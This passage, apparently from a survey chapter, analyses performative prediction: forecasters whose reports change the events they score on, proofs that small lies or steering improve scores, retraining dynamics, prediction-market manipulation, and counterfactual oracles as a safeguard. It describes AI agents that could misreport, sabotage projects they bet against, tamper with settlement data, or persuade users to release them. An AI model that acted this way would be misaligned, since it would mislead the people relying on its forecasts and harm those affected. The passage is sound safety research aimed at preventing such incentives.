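The first part pulls the report towards the true probability. The second part is the extra reward for changing the event, and it is zero when the forecast has no influence, because then $f'(p)$ is zero. At a fixed point the first part is zero, so the forecaster can gain by moving away from the honest answer unless the second part is also zero.

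The biased coin shows why a small lie improves the forecaster's score. If the forecaster announces 76% instead of the honest 75%, the true chance rises to 75.2%. The report is now wrong by 0.8 points, which worsens the Brier score by 0.00006, but the event is also more predictable, which improves the score by 0.0010. The penalty for error grows with the square of the exaggeration, while the gain from influence grows in direct proportion to it, so the gain is larger when the exaggeration is small enough.

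An honest forecast strictly between 0% and 100% can be the best report only if the reaction function or the curve $G$ is flat at that forecast. For the Brier and log scores, $G$ is flat only at 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues show that if the reaction function is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the probability that either condition holds at such a forecast is zero.

They also prove that for any strictly proper rule and any fixed point between 0% and 100%, there is a world in which that forecast is the only honest one and still doesn't score best. If announcing a probability always makes it the true one, every forecast is honest, but some score better than others because a strictly convex $G$ isn't constant. Suppose the influence is slightly weaker, so that the true probability moves a little from the announcement towards, say, 60%. Only 60% is now honest, but if the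 change is small enough, a forecast that clearly scored better than 60% before still does. With one tenth of the influence removed, announcing 90% makes the true probability 87% and gives an expected Brier score of 0.114, while the honest 60% scores 0.240 (lower is better).

These proofs assume that the forecaster knows the reaction function and takes it into account when maximising its score. The next section takes up the empirical question of whether real models do this.

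### How wrong the best report can be

Setting the slope of the reward to zero also gives the size of the error:

$$p - f(p) = f'(p)\,\frac{G'(p)}{G''(p)}.$$

The error is therefore larger when the forecast has more influence. It also depends on the scoring rule through the ratio $G'/G''$. For the Brier score this ratio is $p - 0.5$, so the error is never more than half the steepest slope of the reaction function. For the log score it peaks at about 0.224, near a report of 82%. If 10 more points in the forecast add at most 2.5 points to the true chance, the best report can be wrong by up to 12.5 points under the Brier score and 5.6 under the log score. (Where the best report is 0% or 100%, the formula gives an upper limit instead of the exact error.)

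Oesterheld and colleagues found that, for straight-line reaction functions, these limits are reached for slopes up to 0.5. The worst case depends on where the fixed point lies. Under the Brier score, the best report is often exactly 0% or 100%, even when the outcome is uncertain. The log score prevents this, which matters when preparing for unlikely disasters, because a report of 0% hides the risk.

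They also simulated forecasts over five possible outcomes, scored with a rule equivalent to the Brier score. In each run, the true probabilities were a weighted mixture of five randomly drawn distributions, with the announced probabilities as the weights. They stopped 52 of the 1,000 runs for taking too long. In the remaining 948, the mean error of the best report was 0.100, and the middle half of the errors lay between 0.042 and 0.138. Each error is the straight-line distance between two lists of probabilities. A forecaster who wrongly moves about 7 percentage points from one outcome to another makes an error of 0.100.

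These numbers are weak evidence about real forecasts, because the simulated forecasts had a strong influence. Announcing that one outcome was certain gave a completely different distribution from announcing that another was certain. Researchers rarely know even roughly how steep the reaction function is for real events. *Price as Focal Point* (2026), a study of prediction markets and elections, treats the size of the markets' effect as an open question. Donors and journalists see market prices alongside polls, party data and debates, so the effect of the prices is hard to isolate. The direction of the effect can also vary, since a forecast of certain victory may keep the favourite's supporters at home or rouse the other side.

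### Scoring rules designed to limit the damage

If the error depends on $G'/G''$, a designer can reduce it for a yes-or-no event by choosing a rule that makes this ratio tiny everywhere. Suppose the slope of $G$ is $e^{Kp}$ for some large $K$. Then $G'/G''$ is always $1/K$, and the error is at most the steepest slope of $f$ divided by $K$. A designer who knows a limit on the forecaster's influence can therefore make the error as small as desired by raising $K$.

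Limiting the error in this way makes the stakes extremely uneven. The penalty for a small misreport is proportional to $G''(p)$, which grows exponentially with $p$. To guarantee an error of at most 1 percentage point when the slope of $f$ can be as high as 1, $K$ must be 100. A misreport that costs one cent when the true chance is 50% then costs about 240,000 dollars when it is 67%. No one could pay a human expert on these terms, and Oesterheld and colleagues expect that a model trained this way might forecast much worse near 50% than near 67%. They also prove that under any rule with such a guarantee, the stakes must vary by a factor that grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks, even for probabilities between 25% and 75%.

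The exponential rule also doesn't remove the forecaster's preference for some events over others. In the bank example with $K$ at 100, the best report is a 91.5% chance of a run, which makes the true chance 90.9%. The report is nearly honest, but the bank probably fails. Under this rule, the reward for an honest forecast rises with the probability of a run, so the forecaster strictly prefers the highest fixed point. Under the Brier score, it was indifferent between honest forecasts of 10% and 90%. A mirror-image rule would make it prefer the lowest fixed point. To choose between the two rules, the designer has to know in advance which outcome is better.

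#### Three or more outcomes

With three possible outcomes, even lopsided stakes can't make the error arbitrarily small. A forecaster can misreport in a direction that hardly changes its reward for honest reporting, while the misreport moves the true probabilities in a direction that raises that reward.

Suppose a leading candidate has a 60% chance of winning and two rivals have 20% each, and that this is the only honest forecast. Suppose also that voters drift towards the leader when a forecast shows the rivals as unequal. If the forecaster announces 60%, 30% and 10%, the true chances become 65%, 17.5% and 17.5%. Under the version of the Brier score that Oesterheld and colleagues use, where higher is better, the honest forecast has an expected score of 0.44 and the false one 0.46. The forecaster gains by misreporting the split between the rivals, because doing so makes the leader more likely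 to win.

Raising the stakes doesn't remove this incentive, because it increases both the reward for helping the leader and the penalty for the false split. The rule would have to punish sideways misreports much more heavily than it rewards a more favourable event, and the proof shows that no rule can do this everywhere. Probabilities over three outcomes form a triangle, and forecasts that earn the same reward when honest lie on curves inside it. The sideways penalty is large only where such a curve bends sharply, and a curve around the middle of the triangle can't bend sharply along its whole length. Where it bends gently, some reaction function gives a false report a higher reward than an honest one.

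When influence is small, the proof rules out only guarantees tighter than about 0.013 times the maximum slope of the reaction function, which is a weak limit. The proof is also about the worst possible reaction function, so a designer who knew more about how people respond might do better.

#### Audits

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, adds the possibility that someone checks the forecaster, for example by obtaining its internal documents. The forecaster's expected penalty grows with the gap between its report and the probability before the announcement. Chan counts a report as honest if it matches this earlier probability, whereas a fixed point is a report that is correct after the announcement.

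Suppose an event has a 70% chance beforehand, and its chance then moves one fifth of the way towards the forecast. Without audits, the best report under the Brier score is 76.7%. Audits with an expected penalty equal to the square of the misreport lower this to 72.5%. No finite penalty of this smooth kind lowers it to exactly 70%, for the same reason that a small lie benefited the forecaster in the coin example. Chan proposes paying a constant amount whatever happens and relying on the audit alone. The forecaster then has no reason to influence the event, but this works only if an auditor can tell what the forecaster believed.

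### Why repeated retraining leads to fixed points

A forecaster can end up somewhere other than the performative optimum. Developers often respond to a changing world by retraining their model on recent data. Perdomo and colleagues study an idealised version of this process, in which each new model is the one that would have scored best on the outcomes observed while the previous model was in use.

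For a single repeated event and a strictly proper rule, each retraining replaces the last forecast $p$ with $f(p)$, the frequency with which the event happened under that forecast. With the biased coin, a forecaster that starts at 70% moves to 74%, then 74.8%, then 74.96%, and settles at the honest 75%. It never reaches the optimum of 83.3%, because each update treats the outcomes as given and so doesn't reward changing them. Retraining keeps the part of the earlier formula that pulls the report towards the truth and drops the part that rewards influence.

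A learning method that makes small adjustments can have the same property. Suppose the forecaster announces 90% in the bank example, and after each outcome an algorithm slightly adjusts the forecast in the direction that would have improved its Brier score. Nine times in ten there is a run, which raises the forecast by an amount proportional to 0.1. Otherwise, the adjustment lowers it by an amount proportional to 0.9. These changes cancel on average, so the forecast stays at 90%.

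The result changes if the algorithm tries out different forecasts on live events and reinforces the ones that scored well. Announcements of 100% are followed by runs 94.6% of the time and score better on average than announcements of 90%, so the algorithm learns to announce 100%. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that policy gradients, a common family of reinforcement learning methods, lead to the performative optimum in this way. Less obviously, a developer can also reward influence by comparing several learning algorithms and keeping the one with the best total score on live events, since this favours algorithms that steer those events.

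Oesterheld and colleagues show that prediction markets with many small traders also produce forecasts close to a fixed point. A trader too small to move the price can't use it to influence the event, and so does best by taking the event's probability as given. A single dominant trader could gain by moving the price to change the event.

Retraining doesn't always converge on a stable forecast. For one repeated event, it converges if the slope of the reaction function stays below 1 in absolute value, because each round then shrinks the remaining error. Perdomo and colleagues prove a similar condition for more general models and show that retraining can fail when predictions influence outcomes too strongly. In the example where the government prevents a disaster if the forecast reaches 50%, a forecast of 0% is followed by a disaster, so the next forecast is 100%. The government then acts, no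 disaster happens, and the forecast returns to 0%.

Randomising can restore a kind of calibration even here. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that an algorithm can efficiently find forecasts that pass a wide range of calibration tests, however abruptly people react. In the disaster example, the forecaster could choose at random between 49.9% and 50%. Disasters would follow forecasts of 49.9% but not forecasts of 50%, so they would happen about half the time, and anyone who grouped the two forecasts together would find them well calibrated.

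#### When there are several fixed points

But a calibrated forecast isn't necessarily useful. Suppose any forecast above 50% makes an event certain, any forecast below 50% makes it impossible, and a forecast of exactly 50% gives it a 50% chance. A forecaster who always announces 50% is perfectly calibrated, but their expected Brier score of 0.25 is the worst possible here. Perdomo proves more generally that a forecaster can pass every calibration test of this kind and still have the worst possible score once you account for their influence on the event.

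The same problem arises with the bank, where the public has more at stake. If retraining starts from a forecast of 50%, the forecast falls to 12% after ten rounds and keeps approaching 10%. If it starts from 70%, the forecast rises to 88% after ten rounds and approaches 90%. The third fixed point, 60%, is unstable because the reaction function has a slope greater than 1 there, so any small deviation grows. Retraining does not reward the forecaster for picking a failing bank over a sound one, which removes one of the two faults. But whether the forecast ends up near 10% or 90% now depends on the starting forecast, which may be an accident of old data.

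Someone still has to choose between the fixed points, or the forecaster has to report that there are several, for instance by giving a range. The forecaster can't discover the other fixed points from its own record. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data that a stable forecast produces never contradict it. A newspaper that has settled on 90% will see runs at nine banks in ten, and will have no record of depositors staying calm after it announced 10%.

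## From an incentive to a model that acts on it

The proofs about performative forecasts identify the forecast that scores best when the forecaster can affect the event. They don't show that a real model would find this forecast or give it. A scored forecaster will come to steer events only if four things are true:

1. Its score depends on what actually happens.
2. Its forecasts, or its other actions, affect what happens.
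3. Training, or the choice of which model to keep, credits it for that effect.
4. The model learns to use its influence, or begins to use it once it leaves training.

If any of these is false for a particular system, the argument doesn't apply to that system.

The outcome-trained forecasters described earlier have the dependence on real outcomes. The main exception is when a developer leaves the model itself untrained and uses outcomes only to correct its forecasts afterwards. Platt scaling, for example, uses outcomes to fit only two parameters, which can't implement planning.

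### Archived questions and live questions

Turtel and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B on questions that had already resolved. If the model forecast whether governments would sign a ceasefire in 2025, the outcome was already settled and its answer could not change it. The reaction function is therefore flat, and the part of the reward that favours influence is zero. The other outcome-trained forecasters also learned from resolved questions. This is the best reason to doubt that current training teaches forecasters to influence events.

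An archive can still contain the effects of earlier forecasts. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2023) notes that a close predecessor of the model may have influenced the data. Suppose a newspaper published a forecast from last year's model that a bank had a 90% chance of a run. This year's archive then includes what depositors did after reading it. The new model learns from events that its predecessor influenced, but its own answers can't change the archive.

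A live question is still open when the model answers it, so the answer can affect the outcome if someone reads it and acts on it before the event. Nobody knows how large this effect usually is. For election markets, *Price as Focal Point* suggests looking for natural experiments, in which something moves the market price without changing the candidates' underlying chances. Many live forecasts probably have no effect, either because few people read them or because, as with the weather, readers can't change the event.

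### Influence through actions

A forecaster with tools can also affect events directly. An agent that has forecast an on-time software release could fix the remaining bugs, and one that has bet against the release could add a bug. Neither needs anyone to read its forecast, so keeping forecasts secret doesn't prevent this.

Suppose an agent has committed to a forecast of 90% for an event that has a 90% chance of happening. Its expected Brier score is 0.09. If it then makes the event certain, its score improves to 0.01. An agent that knew in advance that it could do this would forecast 100% and score 0, the best possible score. Its forecasts would also be perfectly calibrated, so no calibration test would reveal that it had caused the events it predicted. But a forecaster that influences events only through its published forecasts usually has to misreport slightly to get the best score.

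The size of the stake matters more here than for honest reporting, because multiplying a proper score by a constant leaves the best report unchanged but can make a costly action worthwhile. If making the event certain costs 20 dollars, the improvement of 0.08 more than covers that cost once a Brier point is worth more than 250 dollars. A larger stake therefore gives a forecaster more reason both to research the event and to interfere with it. On a market, the gain grows with the size of the position. Someone who holds 10,000 one-dollar contracts gains 1,000 dollars on average by raising the event's chance by 10 percentage points.

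According to Oesterheld and colleagues, economists and computer scientists studied actions of this kind before they studied influence through the forecast itself. *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives* (2023) explains that Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) separated desirable actions, such as working to speed up a software release, from undesirable ones. They called a payment scheme *principal-aligned* if it removes the incentive for undesirable actions.

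The bonus discussed earlier, which adds 1 to the Brier reward if the event happens, shows how such a scheme can work. Suppose a programmer forecasts whether a release will be on time, and the chance is 50%. Under the plain Brier reward, sabotage that cuts the chance to 10% raises her expected reward from −0.25 to −0.09. With a bonus of 1 for an on-time release, the same sabotage lowers it from 0.25 to 0.01. But her employer has to know in advance which outcome is better, and the bonus would also reward her for skipping safety tests to meet the deadline. Such schemes can also be expensive, since Shi and colleagues showed that with $n$ forecasters, preventing undesirable actions may cost up to $n$ times as much as paying forecasters who have no influence.

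#### Traders who moved the price they had bet on

People do try to influence events they have bet on when doing so is cheap enough. In February 2026, Polymarket launched a contract that paid one dollar if Bitcoin's price was higher at the end of a five-minute window than at the start. The closing price came from the major exchanges, so someone who held the contract could improve their chance of a payout by buying Bitcoin just before the close.

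Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, found strong signs of such manipulation. After the launch, net order flow on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, rose by about 50% in the last ten seconds of each window. When the contract was priced near even, so that a small price move could decide the outcome, the increase was 3.9 times as large as in other windows. About a quarter of the price movement in these near-even windows reversed within ten seconds. Trades based on real news would have had a more lasting effect on the price.

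Dai and colleagues classed the tenth of windows with the most unusual closing order flow as manipulated, without looking at which side won. In normal windows, a side with a 90% to 100% chance of winning just before the close lost 1% of the time. In manipulated windows where the late trading went against such a side, it lost 34% of the time.

The study attributes $8.2 million in profits to 821 wallets out of about 243,000. Dai and colleagues identified these wallets by their gains in the manipulated windows and had no direct evidence of intent. This method may have picked up some lucky traders, so the timing of the trades and the price reversals are better evidence than the profit figure. The wallets are pseudonymous, and some traders may have used automated systems.

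In August 2026, Polymarket began settling the contract on an average price, which it soon calculated over the final 60 seconds. Traders could still bet on the contract, but a ten-second push could then move the settlement price only a sixth as far, and the signs of manipulation largely disappeared.

A bettor may also be able to tamper with the measurement that settles a bet. Michigan Public (2026) reported a suspected case involving a weather sensor in Paris. The sensor recorded a temperature spike that no other station in the area recorded, and a Polymarket trader won a bet 20 times larger than their usual one. An AI agent that could edit the database or web page used to settle a question would have a similar opportunity.

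### When training credits influence

Even if forecasts affect events, training may not reward a model for influencing them. Whether it does depends on how the developer matches forecasts with outcomes. In the bank example, announcing a 90% chance of a run makes the true chance 90%, and announcing 100% makes it 94.6%. The table compares the Brier scores of these two forecasts under three procedures (lower is better).

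| How the two forecasts are compared | Expected score of 90% | Expected score of 100% | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| On archived events that had a 90% chance | 0.090 | 0.100 | 90% |
| On the same live event, after publishing one of the two at random | 0.072 | 0.077 | 90% |
| On separate live events, after publishing each forecast for its own event | 0.090 | 0.054 | 100% |

The middle row resembles a group of answers in GRPO, the training method described earlier. Publishing 100% makes a run more likely, but this helps both forecasts because both are scored on the same outcome. The average chance of a run is 92.3%, which is closer to 90% than to 100%. Training this way on live questions therefore gives little reward for steering, even though the published forecast affects the event.

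In the last row, each forecast gets the full benefit of its own influence, so exaggerating scores better, as it did earlier when an algorithm reinforced the best-scoring forecasts on live events. A company could also select for exaggeration without further training if it deployed two finished models at different newspapers and kept the one with the better record.

Treutlein and Hudson's *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions* gives Q-learning, a type of reinforcement learning, as another method that can reward influence. Q-learning can estimate the average score that follows each possible forecast, then choose the forecast with the highest estimate. These averages include the effects of the forecasts, so the method finds the performative optimum.

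#### Hidden incentives in a 2020 experiment

A seemingly harmless change to training can expose a learner to an incentive that had no effect under the original algorithm. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested this with small learning systems. It calls an incentive *present* if some behaviour would improve performance. The incentive is *revealed* if the learner would learn that behaviour given unlimited capacity and training, *hidden* if it wouldn't, and *pursued* if the learner actually behaves that way.

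In one of their tests, a learner predicts two random numbers at every step. Both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero at the next step. The learner can make the next step easier to predict by accepting about 0.25 of extra squared error now.

Another test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting raises the agent's reward by 0.5 in the current round but lowers it by 1 in the next. Krueger and colleagues set the learning algorithm to count only the current reward, so the agent should learn to defect.

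Systems given ordinary training almost always behaved as intended in both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth. With large populations (they tried up to 1,000 learners), the systems often sacrificed current performance to make later steps easier. The reward formula was the same, but the selection step favoured learners that were benefiting from their own earlier behaviour.

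Q-learning sometimes failed the prisoner's dilemma test without any selection between learners. In 10 of 30 runs, it learned to cooperate most of the time, but only when the researchers gave it a particular starting state and an artificial first memory. Because the algorithm tended to repeat its last move, it often cooperated just after cooperating, when rewards were higher, and so it overestimated the value of cooperating.

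Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service that predicts which articles users will click on. They ran 20 trials with 20 learners each, with and without selection for accuracy. Selection made the learners accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests and the mix of users change faster. The extra change appeared only among learners with accuracy above 60%, perhaps because weaker learners couldn't exploit the opportunity to influence users.

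Moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that another learner got the benefits of each one's actions, largely fixed the problem in the two simple tests but didn't work well in the news simulation. These systems were tiny, and the researchers built the opportunities for influence into the environments. The results therefore show that selection can reveal a hidden incentive, but not how often it does so in practice.

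Later researchers have applied the finding to forecasters. Treutlein and Hudson cite it to support the earlier point about choosing between learning algorithms by their total scores on live events. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes choosing between saved versions of a model only by their performance on fixed data, which prevents this.

### When a model has never had influence in training

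A model that learned to forecast only from archived questions may later answer live ones, and Hubinger and colleagues explain why its training doesn't determine how it will behave then. The model gained nothing in training by considering its own influence on events, because it had none. But it also never saw a case where its forecast should have affected the event and didn't, so it had no reason to learn that forecasts have no effect. Its training text probably also includes people reasoning about how their own predictions will change what happens.

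In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Hudson and Treutlein compare two policies that would do equally well on archived questions. A model could report the probability it believes, or it could give whichever report has the best expected score. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, these policies produce the same answers as long as the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. Suppose an event will have an 80% chance if the model announces 80% and a 30% chance if it announces 30%. A score-maximiser would announce 80%, because the outcome would then be more predictable. A model that only tries to be honest would have no reason to prefer either forecast.

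Hudson and Treutlein argue that training might favour the honest policy because it is simpler. Both policies require the model to estimate the probability, but maximising the score also requires a calculation that never helps on archived questions. The argument is plausible for a model trained only to forecast, but nobody has shown that training reliably produces the honest policy. It is weaker for today's agents if other training has already taught them to compare actions by their results.

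The same gap exists for actions taken after a forecast. A model might try to give the best forecast it can at the time, or it might try to have been right once the event is over. On archived questions it can't affect the outcome, so both aims produce the same behaviour. If it has tools and the question is still open, only the second aim gives it a reason to make its forecast come true.

Readers can't always protect themselves from a harmful forecast by refusing to go along with it. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a trusted model that predicts a fall in a share price. Every shareholder may prefer the price to stay up, but each is better off selling before the others do, so the forecast can cause a fall that none of them wanted.

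#### Choosing an answer by its expected score

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists four ways a model could start to exploit its influence even though no developer trained it directly to do so. The behaviour could arise through selection between models, generalisation from archived questions to live ones, or a training process that doesn't use gradients, which normally guide the step-by-step adjustments to a neural network. A model could also search through possible forecasts and choose the one with the best expected score.

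Such a search needs no further training. An agent might consider announcing a 10%, 90% or 100% chance of a bank run, predict how depositors would react to each, and submit the forecast with the best expected Brier score. It would then announce 100%. A developer might accidentally create this behaviour with an instruction such as "choose the answer that will get the best score". The instruction would be harmless if the agent treated the chance of a run as fixed when comparing the forecasts.

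Forecasting agents usually search for evidence about the event and then give a probability, which doesn't favour forecasts that would change the event. Taking the median of several answers, as Turtel and colleagues did, doesn't favour them either. But choosing an answer by its expected score would become a more effective way to steer the event as agents get better at predicting how people will react to what they write.

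### What a direct test would need

No published experiment appears to have given a language model a stake in an outside event and a way to change that event, then measured whether the stake affected what the model did. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) comes close in one respect, since its language models trade on a prediction market. But their instructions only let them buy and sell shares, which can move the price but can't change the answer to the question they are betting on.

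The closest evidence comes from Damani and colleagues, who rewarded a model with the Brier term alone. The model learned to give empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence. This case met all four conditions: the score depended on whether the answer was correct, the model controlled the answer, training rewarded the result, and the model learned to exploit it. A language model can therefore learn to make an event more predictable when training rewards it for doing so. But the event here was the correctness of the model's own answer, and the answer and the forecast were parts of the same trained output. Influencing readers or using tools to change an event elsewhere would be a much larger step.

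Researchers could test published forecasts directly by using simulated readers whose reactions they control. The event could have a 70% chance if nobody announces a forecast and, like the biased coin described earlier, a chance of $0.6 + 0.2p$ after a forecast of $p$. A model that ignores its influence should forecast 70%, an honest one that accounts for it 75%, and one that maximises its expected Brier score about 83%. Researchers could train copies of the same model using each of the three procedures in the table above, then give all of them new live questions with a description of how readers react. The copies trained on archived questions would show which policy a model adopts when it first has influence.

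Testing whether a stake changes an agent's actions requires a separate experiment. Researchers could give an agent access to a simulated software project and a contract that pays if the project passes its tests by a deadline. For other agents, chosen at random, the contract would pay if the project fails. If the stake has no effect, the same share of projects should pass in both groups. Random assignment is essential because a helpful agent might fix the software without any stake, and an agent that chose its own bet might bet on what it already expected. With about 390 projects in each group, the experiment would have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between pass rates of 50% and 60%.

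The researchers would also need to vary how the agents acquired the stake. Money promised in a prompt has had little effect on models' performance in other tasks, so finding no effect from such a promise would be weak evidence about an agent trained on its trading profits. The experiment should include agents trained to trade on archived events and agents trained on simulated live events that they could change. If only the second group sabotaged projects they had bet against, that would suggest that training on archived events had kept the incentive hidden. If both groups did, training on archived events would not be enough to prevent sabotage.

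## Counterfactual oracles, scored only on answers nobody reads

A forecaster can gain by using its forecast to influence the event, but only if someone acts on the forecast and the outcome then counts towards its score. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) proposed a way to ensure that no forecast meets both conditions. An *oracle* is an AI system whose only action is to answer questions. Their *counterfactual oracle* is rewarded only when nobody reads its answer.

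### The design and why influence earns nothing

Each question goes through four steps:

1. The operators ask something that a program can check later, such as whether a bank will suffer a run this month.
2. The oracle submits a probability, which nobody sees yet.
3. A random draw decides what happens to the answer. With a small probability, say 1%, it stays hidden from everyone. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an *erasure*.
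4. After an erasure, an automatic system waits for the outcome and scores the answer. Otherwise the oracle receives zero, its task ends, and only then do people read the answer.

Let $I_E$ be 1 if there is an erasure and 0 if there is not. The reward for a forecast $p$ and an outcome $y$ is

$$R = I_E\,S(p,y),$$

where $S$ is a strictly proper scoring rule. Write $\varepsilon$ for the chance of an erasure and $q_0$ for the event's probability given an erasure. The answers that people read add nothing to the expected reward, which is therefore

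$$\varepsilon\,\bigl[q_0\,S(p,1) + (1-q_0)\,S(p,0)\bigr].$$

After an erasure, nobody has seen $p$, so $p$ cannot change $q_0$. The expression in brackets is then the ordinary expected score for an event with probability $q_0$. It no longer depends on the reaction function, and a strictly proper rule makes $p = q_0$ the only best answer.

When its answer is erased, the oracle still scores better if the event is easy to predict. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) explains that this does no harm because the oracle is scored only when nobody reads its answer, so it never has both the incentive and the ability to influence the world. But this is true only if its answer is its only means of influence. An agent with tools could forecast a run and then help to cause one, in case its answer was erased. The operators would have to keep it away from those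 tools until the outcome was known.

The oracle must also have no control over the draw. Under the negative Brier score, a scored answer gets a negative reward on average and an answer people read gets zero, so an oracle that could affect the draw would do better if people read its answer. If the reward were one minus the Brier score, it would do better if its answer were erased.

### The bank run again

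Suppose the bank from the earlier example has a 20% chance of a run if nobody reads a forecast. The table compares the scores of four possible answers, using the same reaction function.

| Announced chance of a run | True chance if depositors read it | Expected Brier score if read answers count | Expected Brier score after an erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 | 0.170 |
| 20% | 15.8% | 0.135 | **0.160** |
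| 90% | 90% | 0.090 | 0.650 |
| 100% | 94.6% | **0.054** | 0.800 |

An ordinary forecaster would again announce that a run is certain, but the counterfactual oracle gets its best score by announcing 20%. When depositors read this, some of them calm down and the true chance of a run falls to 15.8%, so the published forecast is 4.2 percentage points too high. The error doesn't lower the oracle's score, because answers that people read score zero whatever happens.

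The bank is fairly safe in this example only because it was fairly safe to begin with. If the chance of a run without a forecast were 70%, the oracle would announce 70%, which would raise the true chance to 71.8%. The design removes the oracle's reward for steering towards a run but doesn't reward it for preventing one.

Armstrong and O'Rourke ran a small experiment with the same structure. They trained a simple neural network to predict the profits of 26 invented companies, which ranged from 0 to 25 if nobody saw the prediction. If people did see it, the profit became 70% of that figure plus 60% of the prediction. The network learned only from erased rounds, and its error fell to zero in those rounds but not in the others. For a company that would earn 6 without a forecast, the trained network predicts 6, and the company earns 7.8 if that prediction is announced. An announced forecast of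 10.5 would have been correct. The experiment confirms the arithmetic, but it doesn't test the design against a system that could plan to influence people, which such a simple network could not.

Armstrong later adapted the idea to work without a reward, using a sequence predictor, a system that takes a history of observations and predicts the next one. When a prediction is erased before anyone sees it, a marker in the history records the erasure. To get a forecast, the operators ask what comes next given the history and that marker, even though they intend to read the answer. They can also ask without the marker and compare the two predictions. If the predictor gives the bank a 20% chance of a run with the marker and 10% without it, the forecast itself probably has a large effect on whether a run happens.

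### A short list of permitted answers

In Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, people read every answer and every answer is scored. The operators limit the oracle to a short list of answers that they consider harmless. For example, they might ask it which company on a stock exchange will have the best-performing share next week. The reward is 1 for naming the best performer and 0 for the worst, with the rest evenly spaced in between. Armstrong and O'Rourke were worried that a very capable oracle might persuade its users to release it from confinement, which it is unlikely to manage with a single company name.

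A bare probability is already a low-bandwidth answer. A choice among the 101 whole percentages from 0 to 100 carries less than seven bits of information, yet the table shows that this is enough to start a bank run. Cutting the list to 10% and 90% would not help, because the two score equally well. For a language model, a short list still gives some protection, because it keeps the model from attaching a persuasive argument that readers would see with the number.

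Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend this design for questions that are *top answer preserving*, where the best-scoring answer is the same whether or not people read it. A question about tomorrow's weather qualifies, but the bank question doesn't, because the best-scoring of the table's four answers is 20% if nobody reads the oracle's answer and 100% if depositors read it.

### An answer about a world where nobody read it

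Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that the counterfactual question has a false premise, because it supposes that nobody reads the answer and anyone who asks it intends to. If the outcome depends on what readers believe, the answer "describes the wrong world". Heitzig adds that people consult a forecaster precisely so that the answer can influence what they do. The next section covers Heitzig's proposed alternative, an answer in the form of a range.

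How much this matters depends on who is asking. A depositor deciding whether to withdraw money needs the chance of a run given that other depositors have read the same newspaper, and that chance isn't 20%. The error is modest in this example, because the announcement never moves the chance of a run by more than about 8 points, whatever that chance would be without a forecast. If depositors reacted more strongly, the answer could be useless to them.

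Someone who can prevent an event may need to know how likely it is if nobody reads the forecast. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want self-defeating forecasts. In the earlier example, a government prevents a disaster only if the forecast is 50% or more. A counterfactual oracle answers 100%, because the disaster is certain if nobody reads a warning, and the government then prevents it. The forecast is wrong about what actually happens, but the government learns from it what would happen if it didn't act.

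Withholding a forecast may also affect the outcome. If a newspaper prints a forecast every morning, a blank space on the page could frighten depositors, and the oracle's 20% estimate would include the effect of that fright. An operator can reduce this problem by making missing forecasts routine.

### What erasures cost

The oracle learns only from erased answers, and each erasure leaves users without a forecast. Turtel and colleagues trained their forecaster on 7,076 resolved questions. With an erasure rate of 1%, an oracle would have to answer about 700,000 live questions to collect that many scored ones, and it could learn from each erased question only after it resolved. At 10% it would need about 70,000, but one user in ten would get no forecast. Hudson and Treutlein also warn that this kind of training can be slow and expensive.

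Rare erasures also weaken the incentive to do research. The analyst in the earlier example would read her file only if a Brier point was worth more than 125 dollars. If her forecast had a 1% chance of being scored, that threshold would rise to 12,500 dollars.

Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, describes the design as ordinary supervised learning that continues on live questions, with randomly chosen training cases. A developer could first train a model on archived questions and then use a much smaller number of erasures to keep it up to date.

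*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes making the erasure purely hypothetical by asking for the event's probability on the assumption that the answer has no influence, for instance because someone deletes it at once. It warns that if this assumption contradicts the training data, the probability is undefined and any number could pass as valid. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* offers a partial remedy. A model that has never seen people face a blank screen can learn from occasions when they received the answer to an unrelated question. For example, depositors who have read a rainfall forecast know no more about the bank than they would if the screen had been blank.

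#### Hold-out patients

Medicine has a working counterpart to erasure. Hospitals use statistical models to score patients' risk, and doctors treat those with high scores. If the treatment works, those patients do well, and a model retrained on their records may score similar patients as low-risk. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) discusses a remedy in which doctors receive no scores for a randomly chosen group of patients, who can still have all the usual treatments. Their records show what happens under ordinary care, which makes them a sound basis for retraining. Comparing this group with the other patients also shows how much good the scores do. Operators of an oracle could similarly compare read and erased rounds to measure the influence of its forecasts.

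*Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) asks how large the hold-out group should be. A small group gives a less accurate score to everyone else, and a large one leaves more people without a score. A simple model shows how the balance shifts. Suppose that going without a score costs a patient one unit, and that a score trained on $n$ hold-out patients costs each of the others $100/n$ units because of its errors. With $N$ patients, the total cost is

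$$n + (N-n)\,\frac{100}{n},$$

which is lowest when $n = 10\sqrt{N}$. With 10,000 patients the best hold-out group is 1,000 people, or 10%. With a million it is 10,000 people, or 1%. Erasures are therefore much easier to justify for a forecaster that answers a great many similar questions.

### Questions that people will ask again

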